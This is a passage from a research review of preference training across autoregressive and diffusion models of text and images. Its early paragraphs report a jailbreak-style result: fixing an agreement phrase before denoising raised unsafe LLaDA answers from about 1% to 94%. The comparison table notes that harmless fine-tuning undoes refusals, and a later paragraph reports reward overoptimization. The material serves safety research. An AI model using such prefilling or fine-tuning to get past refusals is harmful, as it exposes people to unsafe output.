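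An autoregressive model generates its answer from first token to last, so such experiments can't separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of when it was generated. Masked diffusion models make this possible because an early denoising step may fill in a token anywhere in the text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Beyond Token Positions*. When the models refused a harmful request, the refusal words typically appeared within the first 8% of the denoising steps and the first 8% of the text.

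The researchers then fixed a short phrase of agreement in the answer before denoising began. Placing the phrase at the start of the text raised the share of unsafe answers from the instruction-tuned LLaDA from about 1% to 94%. Placing it three quarters of the way through raised the share to 30%. Position therefore still matters in a diffusion model, but words fixed early in denoising have an effect even when they appear late in the text. In another test, the researchers fixed a single word of refusal at different denoising steps. For the models without instruction tuning, this reduced unsafe answers only when the word was fixed within about the first eight steps.

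In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the model's top choice for some position, but such a word entered the text in only 4%. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a fine-tuned autoregressive model, which still produced a signal for refusing but a stronger one for complying.

These results suggest that early commitment matters in both kinds of language model because neither, in its usual form, changes a word after generating it. They aren't evidence about DPO, since the instruction-tuned LLaDA had only supervised fine-tuning. No comparable measurement seems to exist for images. A diffusion image model can revise every part of a picture at every step, which might make early mistakes easier to undo, but the composition still forms early.

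### What the four combinations show so far

The table below brings together the evidence from this section and earlier ones. "None found" doesn't mean that nobody has made the measurement.

| | Autoregressive text | Autoregressive images | Diffusion text | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | Measured directly | None found | None found | Indirect: higher denoising errors on preferred images |
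| Reward overoptimization | Quality rises, then falls | Realism falls in the larger of two models | None found | Other scores fall in online training; offline DPO unclear |
| Diversity | Falls, mostly during supervised fine-tuning | No comparison with the untrained model found | Falls on programming, but hardly among correct solutions | Falls in several online runs |
| Robustness to flawed data | Flipped labels lower accuracy | None found | Fewer good examples hurt most | Flipped labels shrink the gain |
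| Robustness of safety training | Harmless fine-tuning undoes refusals | None found | None found for later training | Harmless fine-tuning often brings back erased images |

Displacement is well established for autoregressive text. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers toward zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large declines on test data as well as training data. For diffusion images, the main evidence is the rise in both denoising errors that led to Diffusion-SDPO. The other two columns are empty, so we can't yet tell whether the objective causes the pattern in both cases or two different mechanisms produce similar results.

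Researchers could easily fill one gap with Janus-Pro, because they can calculate the exact probability of a preferred image before and after training, as Razin and colleagues did for text. If the probability fell, that would show that the problem can occur without text or a likelihood bound. If it held steady, the squared error in diffusion image models would be a more likely cause.

Overoptimization gives the clearest result. Hong and colleagues got garish colors when they trained Janus-Pro on HPS, and diffusion models trained on human taste also tend toward saturated color. These models generate images in different ways, so the color most likely comes from the reward. Quality also rises and then falls in autoregressive text, which suggests that this general pattern comes from optimizing an imperfect score rather than from diffusion.

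Diversity falls in at least three of the four combinations of architecture and modality, so the likelihood substitute is probably not the main cause. But the sizes of the losses can't be compared, because DivGenBench, sentence embeddings and an AI judge's comparisons measure different things.

### Other differences between the models

The models in the table differ in size and preference data as well as in architecture and modality. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about a billion parameters, while the diffusion language models have between 7 and 100 billion. The preference data range from people's choices in Pick-a-Pic to a reward model's scores for Janus-Pro.

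Differences in training data and learning rates could explain a contrast that looks like an effect of architecture. DPO raised Janus-Pro's T2I-CompBench score by more than 15 points with only 5,600 pairs, while Diffusion-DPO often changes its models only slightly. But Janus-Pro trained on its own images for the benchmark's prompts, whereas the Diffusion-DPO runs used other models' images and very small learning rates. A fair test would have a diffusion model generate four images for each of the same prompts, then train it on the best and worst as scored by the same reward models.

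Bie and colleagues have already built most of what a cleaner experiment on text needs. They converted autoregressive models into LLaDA2.0 by training them to fill in blocks of tokens, with each block depending on the finished blocks before it. A block size of 1 is ordinary autoregressive generation, where the ELBO equals the exact log-probability. They raised the block size in stages to 4,096, which made the whole text one block, and later reduced it again.

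Researchers could apply DPO to versions of the same model with different block sizes, using the same preference pairs. The model's size and original knowledge would stay the same, although the versions would differ in how much conversion training they had received. Blocks of four tokens would be especially useful because their exact probability is easy to calculate if the model fills in one token at a time in random order, which gives only 24 possible orders per block. Researchers could then measure how much of a fall in a preferred answer's ELBO comes from a real loss of probability and how much comes from a looser bound.
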